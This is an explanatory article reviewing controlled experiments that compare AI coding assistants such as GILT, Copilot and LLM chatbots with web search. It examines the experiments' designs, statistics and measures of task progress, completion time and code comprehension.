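# Controlled experiments comparing AI coding assistants with web search: progress, time and understanding

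## What the experiments compare and what they measure

Since 2022, researchers have run controlled experiments in which programmers work on the same tasks with and without an AI coding assistant, a tool that uses a large language model (LLM) to complete, write or explain code. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and code, and produces either in response to a request. Some assistants autocomplete code in the editor, some work through chat, and some are agents that carry out steps themselves, such as running a program and fixing what fails. The experiments measure how much of the task people complete, how long they take, and how well they understand the code afterwards.

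Participants in the search condition may use search engines, documentation and forums, but not an AI assistant. Those in the AI condition may use the assistant, often with web search as well. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that participants keep to the tools their condition allows.

### Getting unstuck with a search engine

A programmer who has to extend someone else's program using a library (a package of ready-made code) she has never seen will eventually get stuck. How programmers then use a search engine is well documented, because Brandt, Guo and colleagues (2009), in *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming*, watched 20 Stanford students build a web chat room and recorded every time they used the browser.

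A web search starts with choosing keywords, which is hard when you don't know the name of the thing you need. One student wanted a page to show new messages without reloading and typed "update web page without reloading php" (PHP is a language for building websites). The student recognized a term in the results and next searched for "ajax update php". The next step is to compare results. The students opened several in separate tabs before judging any of them, then skimmed the pages. Some thought less of the code if the page was full of advertisements. Opening more than one page seems to be normal. In a developer survey that accompanies *CoSQA+* (2024), a benchmark for code search, just over half of the respondents said they typically open two or three pages per query, and two thirds said they need two or three code examples.

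The last step is to adapt an example to one's own program, and people often do this before they fully understand the example. One of the Stanford students copied four lines, deleted two of them at once, changed some names and values and ran the result, all within 90 seconds.

Brandt and colleagues distinguish searches for learning something new, which took tens of minutes, from those for clarifying a half-known detail, which took about a minute, and those for looking up forgotten syntax, which took less than a minute. An experiment that uses an unfamiliar library mostly produces long sessions of the first kind, so its result may not apply to the quick lookups programmers do throughout an ordinary working day.

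A search engine also has no access to the programmer's own project. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) gave ten student developers a 35,000-line program and asked them to repair its user registration. Five could use only the web, and five could use both the web and ChatGPT. One web-only participant spent a long time searching for examples of a function called createUser, with queries such as "js createUser". About forty minutes in, he stopped searching for the name and considered what inputs his own function should take. He then quickly found an example of the step he needed, inserting a row into a database. The general answer was already on the web, but he had to work out for himself which general question fit his problem.

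### Getting unstuck with an AI assistant

With an assistant, the programmer can skip much of that translation by describing the problem in plain words and attaching her own code. A participant in the ChatGPT group pasted in the project files that needed changing and asked for the missing function. Another pasted an error message about a failed "UNIQUE constraint", and ChatGPT replied that the database already held a user with that email address. He did not believe the reply, so he added some lines to print what the program was doing and found that it was correct.

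Programmers using an assistant still have to judge what they find, but at a different point. With search, they do most of this before copying, when they decide which page to trust and whether its example fits. An assistant gives them one answer already fitted to their code, and they judge it afterwards, if at all. For example, a third participant in the same group asked ChatGPT how to connect two functions, got advice based on a wrong guess about what one of them did, and spent the next hour stuck on the resulting problems.

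### Why web search is the baseline

*A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (Ko, LaToza and Burnett, 2013) describes the standard design, in which everyone gets the same instructions, tasks and working environment, and only the tool differs. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the difference between the two tools, so what the experiment measures depends on which tool the AI assistant is compared with. If the group without AI had no help, the experiment would mostly measure the value of being able to look things up. That value is not in doubt, and programmers could look things up long before LLMs.

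In practice, AI assistants displace some web search. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published up to December 2024, and the benefit that came up most often was less searching for code online. Many programmers still search, however. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of 16,664 respondents said they look for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI. The first figure may be high because Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, and people who answer its survey probably like searching more than most.

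People often use AI assistants and web sources together. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that, in a survey of almost 900 users about how they learn, 1% used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. This is a good reason to let participants in the AI condition use the web too. The experiment then measures the effect of adding an assistant to the tools people already have, which is closer to the choice they actually face than replacing web search with AI.

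### Progress, time and understanding

The experiments measure three kinds of outcome. Sub-task progress is the number of small, separately graded steps that a participant completes correctly within a fixed time. Completion time is how long a participant takes to finish a task or sub-task. A comprehension measure tests what the participant understands or remembers after the task, such as through a quiz or a search for errors that the researchers planted in the code. Anderson and colleagues tested comprehension by asking prepared questions and having each participant sketch how the parts of the system fit together.

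Time was the most common performance measure in the review by Mohamed and colleagues, used in 12 of the 39 studies, while their inventory of instruments includes no comprehension tests. This is partly because they were reviewing research on productivity, but it still suggests that researchers have paid more attention to time than to understanding.

To measure progress, researchers use a fixed-time experiment, in which everyone works for the same period and the researchers count what they get done. Completion time is measured in a fixed-output experiment, where everyone works towards the same finished product and the researchers record how long it takes. The trials of GitHub Copilot and those by the evaluation group METR measure completion time.

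With a fixed time limit, researchers get a usable score from every participant, including those who come nowhere near finishing. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), a study of tools that explain security warnings in code, gave participants fifteen minutes for five warnings and told them they were not expected to finish, so that they would not rush. However, the score depends on how the researchers divide the task into steps. If step three needs the result of step two, a participant stuck on step two gets the same score whether or not they could have done the later steps. The task also has to be the right difficulty, because if nearly everyone finishes early or nobody makes progress, the two groups score about the same even if one tool is more helpful.

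Fixing the output gives a completion time that managers and economists can use directly, but researchers have to define when timing starts and stops. They must decide whether reading the instructions counts, and whether the task ends when the code first works or when the programmer is convinced that it works. Ko and colleagues point out that people can hurry and do worse, so they advise measuring both time and success. Some participants never finish, which leads to the problem of capped times.

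### Who gets which tool

Random assignment keeps participants' skill and habits from determining which condition they get. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest AI users would pick AI, and the result would reflect their enthusiasm or experience as much as the tool.

In a between-subjects design, each participant works in only one condition, and the researchers compare the groups. This design is simple, and sometimes it is the only option. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) explains that it used this design because people learn from their first attempt at a task, so they cannot do the same one twice, and building a second task of similar complexity was not feasible. The drawback is that programmers differ enormously in speed, and those differences can easily hide the effect of a tool.

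In a within-subjects, or crossover, design, each participant works in every condition, on different tasks, and is compared with themselves. A slow programmer is slow in every condition, so that slowness doesn't affect the comparison. In the study of security warnings, assigning each participant to only one condition would have required roughly twice as many people for a comparable chance of detecting a real difference (statistical power).

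When each participant uses both tools, the tasks and their order can distort the result. Suppose that, with web search, task A takes 30 minutes and task B takes 40. People are 5 minutes faster on whichever task they do second, because they have warmed up, and the assistant saves 6 minutes on either task. If everyone did task A with AI first and then task B with search, the average times would be 24 and 35 minutes, and the assistant would seem to save 11. Counterbalancing prevents this by varying the order and pairing of tasks and conditions so that neither condition has an advantage, which requires four groups when there are two tasks and two conditions.

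| Group | First task | Second task | Minutes with AI | Minutes with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with AI | B with search | 24 | 35 |
| 2 | A with search | B with AI | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | B with AI | A with search | 34 | 25 |
| 4 | B with search | A with AI | 19 | 40 |
| Average | | | 26.5 | 32.5 |

No single group shows the correct time saving, and in group 3 the assistant appears to add 9 minutes. But when the groups are the same size, the averages differ by exactly 6 minutes, which is the time the assistant saves.

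This works only if people warm up equally whichever tool they use first. If the assistant taught people something about a library that both tasks use, groups 1 and 3 would carry that knowledge into their search task, and the assistant would look less useful than it is. Comprehension tests can affect the second task too, because participants who take a quiz after the first will expect another and may read the code differently. Crossovers also take longer, so participants may get tired or bored.

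### Reading the numbers

A between-subjects experiment with 40 people in each group might find the same 6-minute saving, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes within each group. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the group's average.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. Here it is about 0.03, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

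A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. Here the interval runs from about 0.7 to 11.3 minutes, so the data fit a trivial saving nearly as well as a large one.

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here d is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb. Because d has no units, we can use it to roughly compare results measured in minutes with results measured in quiz points.

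### Finishing more while understanding less

There are good reasons to expect that progress, time and understanding often won't change together, so measuring only one of them may not be enough.

One reason is the kind of help people ask for. Research on learning distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, asking for hints to solve the problem yourself, from executive help-seeking, asking for the answer to be done with it. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) applies this distinction to students who program with AI and warns that the tool's convenience may strengthen the executive habit. Search allows the same habit, as the student with the four copied lines shows. But fitting in a web example written for another program usually takes at least a little reading, while code from an assistant can already use the right names.

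The participant who pasted her files into ChatGPT soon had code for every sub-task, so a count of steps attempted would have overstated her progress. She misunderstood how the web page connected to the rest of the program and could not trace the errors that appeared in testing. Because her prompts contained the same misunderstanding, ChatGPT's suggestions did not help, and she never got the registration working.

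In an experiment where everyone completes the same task, the faster group spends less time with the code before the quiz, so it may score lower even if it learned just as much per minute. Giving everyone the same amount of time removes that difference, but participants who get further will have seen more of the material that the quiz might cover.

Using an AI assistant could still either improve or reduce a programmer's understanding. Another participant in the ChatGPT group asked for a code change and then, in a separate prompt, for a detailed explanation of the reasons behind it. A programmer who works this way and uses the time she saves to read the code could plausibly understand more than someone who spent that time comparing web pages.

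## An explanation tool in the editor against web search

*In-IDE Generation-based Information Support with a Large Language Model* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2023) compared web search with GILT, a tool that explains code inside the editor. The final version of the paper, *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering. GILT used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than those in today's assistants. Participants completed more sub-tasks with GILT than with a search engine. There was no clear difference in time or understanding, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large one.

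### What the tool does

GILT is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. A programmer highlights some code and clicks a button, and the extension sends the code to the model with a ready-made request. The Overview button gives a short summary of the code. The API button gives an explanation of the library functions that the code calls (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a library offers). The Concept button gives background ideas from the subject area, and the Usage button shows an example of the library in use. The programmer can also type her own question, to which the extension attaches her code, and then ask follow-up questions.

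Nam and colleagues illustrate the tool with five lines from a program that displays a 3D model of a rabbit. The lines load the model, rotate it using a transformation matrix (a grid of numbers that determines where each point ends up) and move it. The Overview button gave a one-sentence summary, the API button a line-by-line account, and the Concept button definitions of three terms, including "transformation matrix". The Usage button gave an example that mostly repeated the same lines with a comment above each step.

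The line-by-line account wrongly describes the matrix as reflecting the rabbit along the x-axis, then the y-axis and then the z-axis. Such a matrix would affect all three axes alike, but this one affects the x-axis differently from the other two. A participant new to 3D graphics would have had little chance of noticing the mistake. Programmers can often find errors in code by running it, but they can't check an explanation that way.

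GILT has no button for generating code, but programmers can get code by typing a question. The reply to "How can I move bunny to sit upright?" contained a new matrix, ready to paste, and the name of the function to use it with. One participant liked that the tool "generated code that could easily be used" in the task. The experiment therefore compared web search, in practice, with a small coding assistant that could also explain.

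### The tasks

Thirty-two people took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. In this within-subjects study, each person worked on one task with GILT and another with a search engine. One task involved making charts with the Bokeh library, and the other involved 3D rendering with the Open3D library. For each task, participants received starter code and had 20 minutes to make as many of four requested changes (sub-tasks) as they could.

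One sub-task was to make the bunny sit upright, which in the library's terms is a rotation and can be done with a transformation matrix. The instructions avoided such keywords, so participants could not find the right function just by copying the instructions into a search engine. They had to work out which code would achieve the goal, or get help doing so.

This wording is realistic, but it probably favours GILT. A web search for how to make a bunny sit upright is unlikely to lead to a page about matrices, while GILT, given the same words and the code, can produce a matrix straight away. The advantage would be smaller for a programmer who already knows the name of what she needs.

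Everyone worked in the same online copy of the editor. The researchers did not ask participants to think aloud, because talking would have affected the times. After each task, participants answered three quiz questions about what the library functions in the starter code do.

The researchers saw 18 people one-on-one and another 15 in groups of two to five, with one researcher supervising each group. They later excluded one of the 33, a member of the five-person group who had not followed the instructions for using the tool. They discovered this only after the session, which suggests that one supervisor could not watch five people closely.

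### More progress with GILT

Nam and colleagues estimated the tool's effect using regression, which separates the effect of one factor from the effects of others. The other factors were participants' ratings of their own programming experience, their experience with the kind of task and their familiarity with AI tools.

The tool's estimated effect on the number of sub-tasks completed was 0.47, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.16. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, which makes it statistically significant (p < 0.01).

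Nam and colleagues interpret the result as 0.47 more sub-tasks with GILT. However, they used a quasi-Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which normally estimates the logarithm of the count:

log(expected number of sub-tasks) = constant + 0.47 × tool + terms for experience

Here "tool" is 1 for GILT and 0 for search. Adding 0.47 to the logarithm of the count multiplies the count by e^0.47, or about 1.6. On this reading, participants completed about 60% more sub-tasks with GILT. Someone who would complete 1.5 sub-tasks with search would complete 2.4 with GILT, a gain of 0.9.

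This reinterpretation is not what Nam and colleagues wrote, but other figures in their paper support it. They also used a quasi-Poisson regression for the quiz, with a constant of −1.81. If the coefficients were numbers of correct answers, a participant who used search and rated herself 1 on all three experience scales would have an expected score of −1.29 out of 3, which is impossible. If the coefficients are logarithms, her expected score is about 0.3.

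The same check works for a regression predicting how often people used GILT's features. If its coefficients are read as logarithms, they imply that a typical participant used the features about 15 times, which matches the average in the usage logs. Reading them as plain counts would imply fewer than three uses.

The table converts the main estimates on this basis. Each 95% confidence interval covers 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

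| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | GILT compared with search | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks completed, all participants | 0.47 (0.16) | 1.6 times as many | 1.2 to 2.2 times |
| Sub-tasks completed, professionals | 0.57 (0.22) | 1.8 times as many | 1.1 to 2.7 times |
| Sub-tasks completed, students | 0.29 (0.25) | 1.3 times as many | 0.8 to 2.2 times |
| Quiz score | 0.29 (0.28) | 1.3 times as high | 0.8 to 2.3 times |
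| Completion time | −9.10 seconds (57.26) | 9 seconds shorter | 121 seconds shorter to 103 seconds longer |

So GILT very likely helped people get further in these tasks, but the gain could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than double.

### How much of the gain came from the language model

Besides having a language model, GILT differed from a browser in two ways. It was inside the editor, so participants did not have to switch windows, and it attached their code to their questions automatically. More than half of the participants mentioned benefits of this setting, such as less switching and less time spent browsing. Of the 19 people who compared GILT with ChatGPT, 17 mentioned advantages of GILT, and one of the main ones was the attached code. ChatGPT is also an LLM, so these advantages must come from something other than having a language model.

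Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the in-editor design may have helped more than the LLM did. As evidence against this, they cite two older studies of search tools built into an editor. They say neither study found a statistically significant difference from the control group.

The abstracts of those studies give a different impression. *Example-Centric Programming* (Brandt, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2010) tested Blueprint, a search tool inside the editor that adds information about the programmer's code to each query. Participants wrote significantly better code and found examples significantly faster with Blueprint than with a standard browser. *AmAssist* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) presented a tool that tracks a developer's activity in the editor and uses it to form queries and refine results, and also concluded from a user study that the tool helped.

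These studies may have found no difference on some individual measures, but they suggest that putting search in the editor and adding context from the code can help even without an LLM. Part of GILT's advantage therefore probably comes from these features. Researchers could measure how much by adding a third condition with a search tool like Blueprint.

Saving time on web pages is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though. *Example-centric programming* (Brandt, 2010) reports that programmers in one study spent 19% of their time on online information. If GILT had saved all of that time and nothing else, people would have completed about 23% more work, well below 60%. But 23% is within the confidence interval, and people could have spent a larger share of their time online in Nam and colleagues' tasks.

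The way the researchers counted progress may also have favoured GILT. They excluded a sub-task if the participant guessed the solution without first using GILT or a search engine, because a lucky guess isn't evidence about the effect of either tool. But the tool participants had may have affected how often they guessed.

Suppose a participant can solve two sub-tasks in either condition, and one is easy enough to guess. Because GILT is quick to open, she asks it about both, and both count. With search, she guesses the easy one before opening the browser, so only the other counts. GILT then appears to double her progress even though it didn't help her solve any more sub-tasks. If people guessed more often with GILT, the bias would favor search. Counting every correct sub-task would have avoided the problem.

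Participants also got a tutorial for GILT, with a demonstration of each feature and three example prompts. They got no tutorial for web search, because Nam and colleagues expected everyone to be fluent with search engines already. That seems reasonable, since without the GILT tutorial participants would have spent some of their 20 minutes learning what the buttons did, and the experiment would have compared a new tool with one they had used for years. The result therefore applies to people who have had a short introduction to the tool.

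### Professionals and students

Nam and colleagues also analysed progress separately for the 16 professionals and 16 students. The tool's estimated effect was 0.57 for professionals (standard error 0.22) and 0.29 for students (standard error 0.25). Only the estimate for professionals is statistically significant. They concluded that professionals benefited more, and they state in the abstract of the final version that the benefits differ between the two groups.

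The experiment does not establish this. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a common mistake in applied research. Researchers try to explain the difference between a significant effect and a non-significant one without checking whether that difference is itself significant.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a later post, shows how misleading this can be. Most people would ignore a result with a p-value of 0.2 and regard one with a p-value of 0.005 as strong evidence, yet the two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 times that of each estimate. The difference is then only about 1.1 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a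 difference of that size.

The p-values for GILT are similar to those in this example, at roughly 0.015 for professionals and 0.25 for students. The difference between the two estimates is 0.57 − 0.29 = 0.28, with a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.25²), or about 0.33, which gives a p-value of about 0.4. If GILT helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would appear in about two out of five such experiments. The researchers would have needed about 170 participants for a difference of this size to be statistically significant.

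Nam and colleagues were aware of some of these limits. They would have preferred to test the difference directly, in a single regression, but did not have enough data. They divided people by occupation because it was simple, and had no theory that favored it. Of the 16 professionals, 13 were researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional software developers.

Oddly, in the regression for students, those who reported more programming experience tended to make less progress (p < 0.1). This may just reflect how unreliable estimates from 16 people are.

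Nam and colleagues suggest that professionals might benefit more because of how they wrote prompts and handled the replies. Writing a good prompt requires understanding the problem, which novices often don't, even though they need the most help. Students tended to accept the suggested code with little scrutiny, while professionals were better at debugging it and picking out the useful parts.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the case of the student in the study by Anderson and colleagues whose prompts repeated her own misunderstanding, but the difference it explains may not exist. Researchers could test it by comparing the prompts of people who made a lot of progress with those of people who made little, whatever their occupation.

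There is better evidence that people with different habits used GILT differently. People more familiar with AI tools typed more questions. On the logarithmic reading, each extra point on the five-point familiarity scale was associated with about 1.2 times as many typed questions and 1.5 times as many follow-up questions. People who prefer to learn from tutorials and how-to videos asked about 1.8 times as many follow-up questions as those who prefer to tinker. Neither trait was clearly associated with how much people used the tool overall.

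### Time and understanding

The estimated completion time was 9 seconds shorter with GILT than with search, with a standard error of 57 seconds. The confidence interval runs from about two minutes shorter to almost two minutes longer, so it includes both a large saving and a large delay relative to the regression's constant of just over five minutes. Progress can rise even if the average time does not fall, since people who get further may reach harder sub-tasks.

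The quiz results are just as uncertain. The estimate is 0.29, with a standard error of 0.28, so scores were about 1.3 times as high with GILT, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. In the first version of the paper, Nam and colleagues suggest that the tool may help people make more progress "without sacrificing their speed and code understanding abilities". They found no loss of understanding, but an experiment of this size would probably not have detected one even if GILT lowered scores by a third. A drop would have been statistically significant only if scores were more than 40% lower with GILT than with search.

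The quiz was also very short, with three questions per task, so each participant could only score from 0 to 3. Experience with the kind of task did clearly predict the score. On the logarithmic reading, each extra point on the experience scale went with a score about 1.5 times as high. So the quiz partly measured what people already knew, which makes it harder to see what they learned during the 20 minutes.

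The researchers did not include a term for the participant or the task in their regressions, so they treated each person's two results as if they came from two different people. This loses much of the benefit of a within-subjects design and usually widens the confidence intervals.

Nam and colleagues say they left out these terms because each participant and each task appears only once in each condition. But two results per person, one with each tool, are enough for a paired comparison, which the researchers used to analyse participants' ratings of the tools.

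In the abstract of the first version, Nam and colleagues wrote that their approach "can aid code understanding more effectively than web search", which is a stronger claim than the quiz supports. In the final abstract, they wrote that it can aid task completion more than web search, which is what they had found. The final title still refers to code understanding, so it could easily mislead someone who reads only the title.

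### Handing over the reading

Nam and colleagues noticed that some participants changed the program without reading much of its code, and called this "comprehension outsourcing". These participants could describe the change they wanted and paste in the result. One was surprised by "how little I had to know about (or even read)" the code before changing it. The researchers suggest that this outsourcing may be why the times and quiz scores showed no clear difference. Perhaps GILT's explanations helped some people understand the code while its ready-made answers let others avoid reading it, and the two effects cancelled out.

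The usage logs fit this idea. Participants used Overview most often, an average of 4.76 times each, but their ratings of its importance did not match how much they used it. Nam and colleagues think people may have clicked it to give later questions context or to make the other buttons available, and not for the summary itself. The next most used features were questions with code attached, at 4.12 times, and follow-up questions, at 2.88. The API, Concept and Usage buttons, which offer the most direct help with learning a library, together account for only about 2 of the 15 uses per person.

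The time limit probably encouraged this. Nam and colleagues report that participants, who had 20 minutes for four sub-tasks, put completing them ahead of fully understanding the code. A programmer who has to maintain the same code for a year has more reason to read the explanations, so the researchers call for longer studies in real projects. The concern still deserves attention, especially since some later experiments found lower quiz scores with AI.

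If participants handed much of the thinking to GILT, the work should have felt less demanding. The researchers measured this with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from −10 to 10. Average mental demand was 3.3 with GILT and 3.8 with search, and average effort was 3.3 with GILT and 3.4 with search. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread outsourcing, though people may have saved effort on one sub-task and spent it on the next.

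Participants felt less rushed with GILT than with search, rating time pressure 2.6 on average, compared with 4.0. They also felt more successful (3.3 compared with 1.6), which matches the greater progress they made with GILT. Both differences are statistically significant. Participants also rated GILT as more useful and easier to use (p < 0.001), but they knew which tool was new and may have rated it generously.

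Average frustration was slightly higher with GILT (1.0) than with web search (−0.1), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants had trouble finding a prompt that worked. One never got the code they wanted and complained that the tool "took up all my time". Nam and colleagues observed that a badly worded question did more harm with GILT than with a search engine. A poor search query may still return one useful page among several, whereas GILT gives only one answer.

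A participant could get stuck even when GILT supplied plenty of code. On the last sub-task of their second task, one participant received about 15 lines of code that were entirely new to them. The participant wanted to know why the tool had suggested those lines and where to put them in the program.

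## Autocomplete and chat against a browser alone

The way an assistant presents code may affect how much it helps, because several unfamiliar lines are harder to take in at once than one at a time. In *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) compared an autocomplete tool and a chatbot with a browser alone. Programmers got more done per minute with either assistant, and the measured quality of their code did not clearly change. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the code.

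### Three tools and three tasks

Each of the 24 participants worked in three conditions, all with a code editor and a web browser they could use to search. The first condition had no AI assistant. In the second, the editor had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code at the cursor as the programmer types. In the third, it had a chat panel that used OpenAI's GPT-3.

Participants needed only a basic knowledge of Python. Nine were professional software developers, and the others had coding experience from studies and personal projects. Some knew Copilot and ChatGPT very well and others hardly at all. The researchers started with 29 people but excluded five, some of whom had used ChatGPT in the browser-only condition.

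The three tasks were to count words in a web page's text, transform a table of car production figures, and add text to a PDF template. Participants had 15 minutes for each, after a video tutorial on the tool they would use. A pilot showed that an assistant could complete a whole task if given all the requirements, so the researchers split each task into small sub-tasks and provided starter code to make participants engage with the program.

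This split probably still favoured the assistants, as the task wording did for GILT, because a programmer can paste a clearly worded sub-task straight into a chat panel. One participant remarked that real coding tasks are rarely laid out so that you can just copy them. Weber and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the instructions were equivalent in all conditions, but the same instructions can help more with one tool than another.

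To balance the order in which participants used the tools, the researchers used a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and each column. With three tools, the rows could be browser then autocomplete then chat, autocomplete then chat then browser, and chat then browser then autocomplete, so that each tool comes first, second and third equally often. However, these three orders do not balance which tool people used immediately before. For example, nobody goes directly from chat to autocomplete. That could matter, because one participant said going back to Google can feel very inefficient to someone used to AI.

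### More work per minute

Participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute with either assistant than with the browser alone. The researchers used a per-minute rate because some people finished early and others ran slightly over the 15 minutes. They say the result matches the GitHub Copilot trial, where people finished 56% sooner, but that is a larger gain because it means working more than twice as fast.

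The statistical evidence is weaker than the 65% suggests. An overall test of the three conditions gave a p-value of 0.037. Kendall's W, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how consistently the conditions ranked across participants, was only 0.137. This low value implies that in roughly a third of the comparisons between an assistant and the browser, the same person worked faster with the browser alone.

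Direct comparisons of each assistant with the browser gave much lower p-values, below 0.001. The overall test uses only each person's ranking of the conditions, while the direct comparisons also use the size of the differences between them. Both results would make sense if some people were slightly faster with the browser and others were much faster with an assistant.

A few very fast people can also raise an average a lot. Suppose five programmers each implement 0.5 requirements per minute with the browser. With an assistant, four of them reach 0.6 and the fifth reaches 1.7. The average rises by 64%, but four of the five gained only 20%. Weber and colleagues found outliers like this, who implemented up to three times as many requirements per minute as their peers. So the assistants probably helped, but the typical participant may have gained less than 65%.

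### Code quality

The share of implemented requirements that worked correctly did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.73). However, 14 of the 24 participants got everything they implemented right with the browser alone, so an assistant could not have improved their scores. Twelve got everything right with autocomplete and 13 with chat.

The researchers also calculated a maintainability index from features of the code such as its number of branches. The median was within a point of 73 in every condition. This is mildly reassuring, but the programs were only 45 to 135 lines long, and maintenance problems usually appear in larger programs that people have to change later.

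Code from the autocomplete condition contained significantly more comments, but most of them just restated the next line. Describing the desired code in a comment is one way to get a suggestion from Copilot, so the higher count is weak evidence of better documentation.

Participants rated their own performance higher with the assistants, even though the measured quality was about the same. Weber and colleagues think this may be a sign of too much trust in AI.

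The researchers organised their measures using SPACE, a framework that divides productivity into satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Mohamed and colleagues also overstate the result when they write in their review that the experiment found significant gains in all five. For performance, which covers code quality, only participants' own ratings improved. For communication, the researchers counted how much code people accepted from their tools, and accepting more is not in itself a gain.

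This confusion is understandable because researchers use so many different measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, though individual studies typically used only five.

### Short suggestions and long answers

Participants wrote a smaller share of the code themselves with either assistant than with a browser alone (p < 0.001). They accepted many short suggestions from Copilot and a few much longer pieces from the chatbot.

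| Code accepted from the assistant | Autocomplete | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of snippets | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Average snippet length | 43 characters | 205 characters |
| Median snippet length | 42 characters | 111 characters |
| Average total length | 514 characters | 818 characters |

A typical Copilot snippet was about one line long, close to the 36-character average in the browser-only condition. The difference in total length between the two assistants was not statistically significant, and neither assistant clearly led to more requirements per minute.

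Both assistants almost entirely replaced the browser. Only four participants still used it with autocomplete, and two with chat. People could ask the chatbot instead of searching, but autocomplete has no obvious place to ask a question. One experienced participant got around this by typing questions as comments in the code.

Participants reported different drawbacks with chat and autocomplete. Six disliked switching between the editor and the chat panel, and three said the chatbot gave them too much information. With Copilot, five had trouble understanding the generated code quickly, and five complained that it did not produce the lines they expected. Reading one suggested line is easier than reading a whole function, but the programmer has to judge suggestions more often.

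### Finished in four minutes

One participant completed the autocomplete task in just under four minutes. They copied in the description of each feature and let Copilot write most of the code. As far as the researchers could tell, the participant did not thoroughly check whether it worked. They still implemented an above-average number of requirements correctly.

This participant did very well by the experiment's measures. Skipping the checks helped, because time spent reading the code lowers the number of requirements per minute. But nobody asked the participant to explain the program or find a fault in it, so we don't know what they understood. Another participant said they "tended to put less effort" into understanding the code with AI, and a third generated the code first and read it afterwards. A short quiz after each task could have shown whether these habits affected their understanding.

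Some participants may have finished quickly without cutting corners. Another participant took three and a half minutes with autocomplete and less than three with chat, but was similarly fast with the browser alone, so skill probably explains much of that speed.

### The same models as autocomplete and chat

Copilot and the chatbot used related but different models, so Weber and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the interface from that of the model. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the interfaces more cleanly by offering models from the same families as both autocomplete and chat. The study analysed results from 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students, who each worked in only one condition.

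Three groups had autocomplete, using Meta's CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Three more had chat versions of the same models. Another group had a chatbot using the newer GPT-4o, and a group of 39 had no LLM. Everyone had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Some tasks were interview-style puzzles, while others involved rearranging tables of data or editing existing code.

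The group without an LLM could not look anything up. The instructions prohibited everyone from using outside resources such as Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT, and the editor blocked text pasted from elsewhere. The results therefore don't show whether an assistant is better than web search.

People without an LLM took an average of 400 seconds per completed task. With autocomplete and chat combined, people using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04) and those using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less (p = 0.12). People using GPT-4o took 60 seconds less (p = 0.10). Those using the weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took about 10 seconds longer than people without AI. Only the GPT-3.5 difference is statistically significant.

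No model significantly increased the number of tasks completed. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so saving 78 seconds on each would free up less than five minutes. That is not enough for another task, which would take more than five minutes even with GPT-3.5. A longer session might have shown a difference. As with GILT, people may also have reached harder tasks with an assistant, which would raise their average time.

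Autocomplete and chat led to fairly similar performance when the underlying model was of the same type, but people rated chat as much more helpful (p < 0.001). People completed tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted only 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. A company that judged its assistant by how often users accept suggestions could therefore easily choose the wrong model.

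### Does a stronger model help more?

Mozannar and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time between the GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 chatbots. They suggest that beyond a certain point, better scores on coding benchmarks may not bring practical benefits.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers planned for 50 people per group but got about 30, which makes a moderate difference hard to detect. They also added the GPT-4o group later, after the model's release, so participants were not randomly assigned to GPT-4o or an older model.

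Their comparison of older chatbots is uncertain. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, but people with GPT-3.5 were only 8.3% faster than people with CodeLlama-34b. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so the true benefit could be substantial.

The experiment may also have limited how much a stronger model could help, because it restricted the context available to the assistants. They did not receive the task description unless the participant typed it in, and the chatbots could not see the code in the editor. Participants often complained about the lack of context.

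This may also help explain why the gains were smaller than in the experiment by Weber and colleagues. Taking 322 seconds per task instead of 400 means working about 24% faster, compared with 65% in their experiment, even though the comparison group here had no browser. The mix of tasks probably mattered too. With an LLM, people solved data tasks 26% faster but took 11% longer on the puzzles, where looking up the right function is less likely to help.

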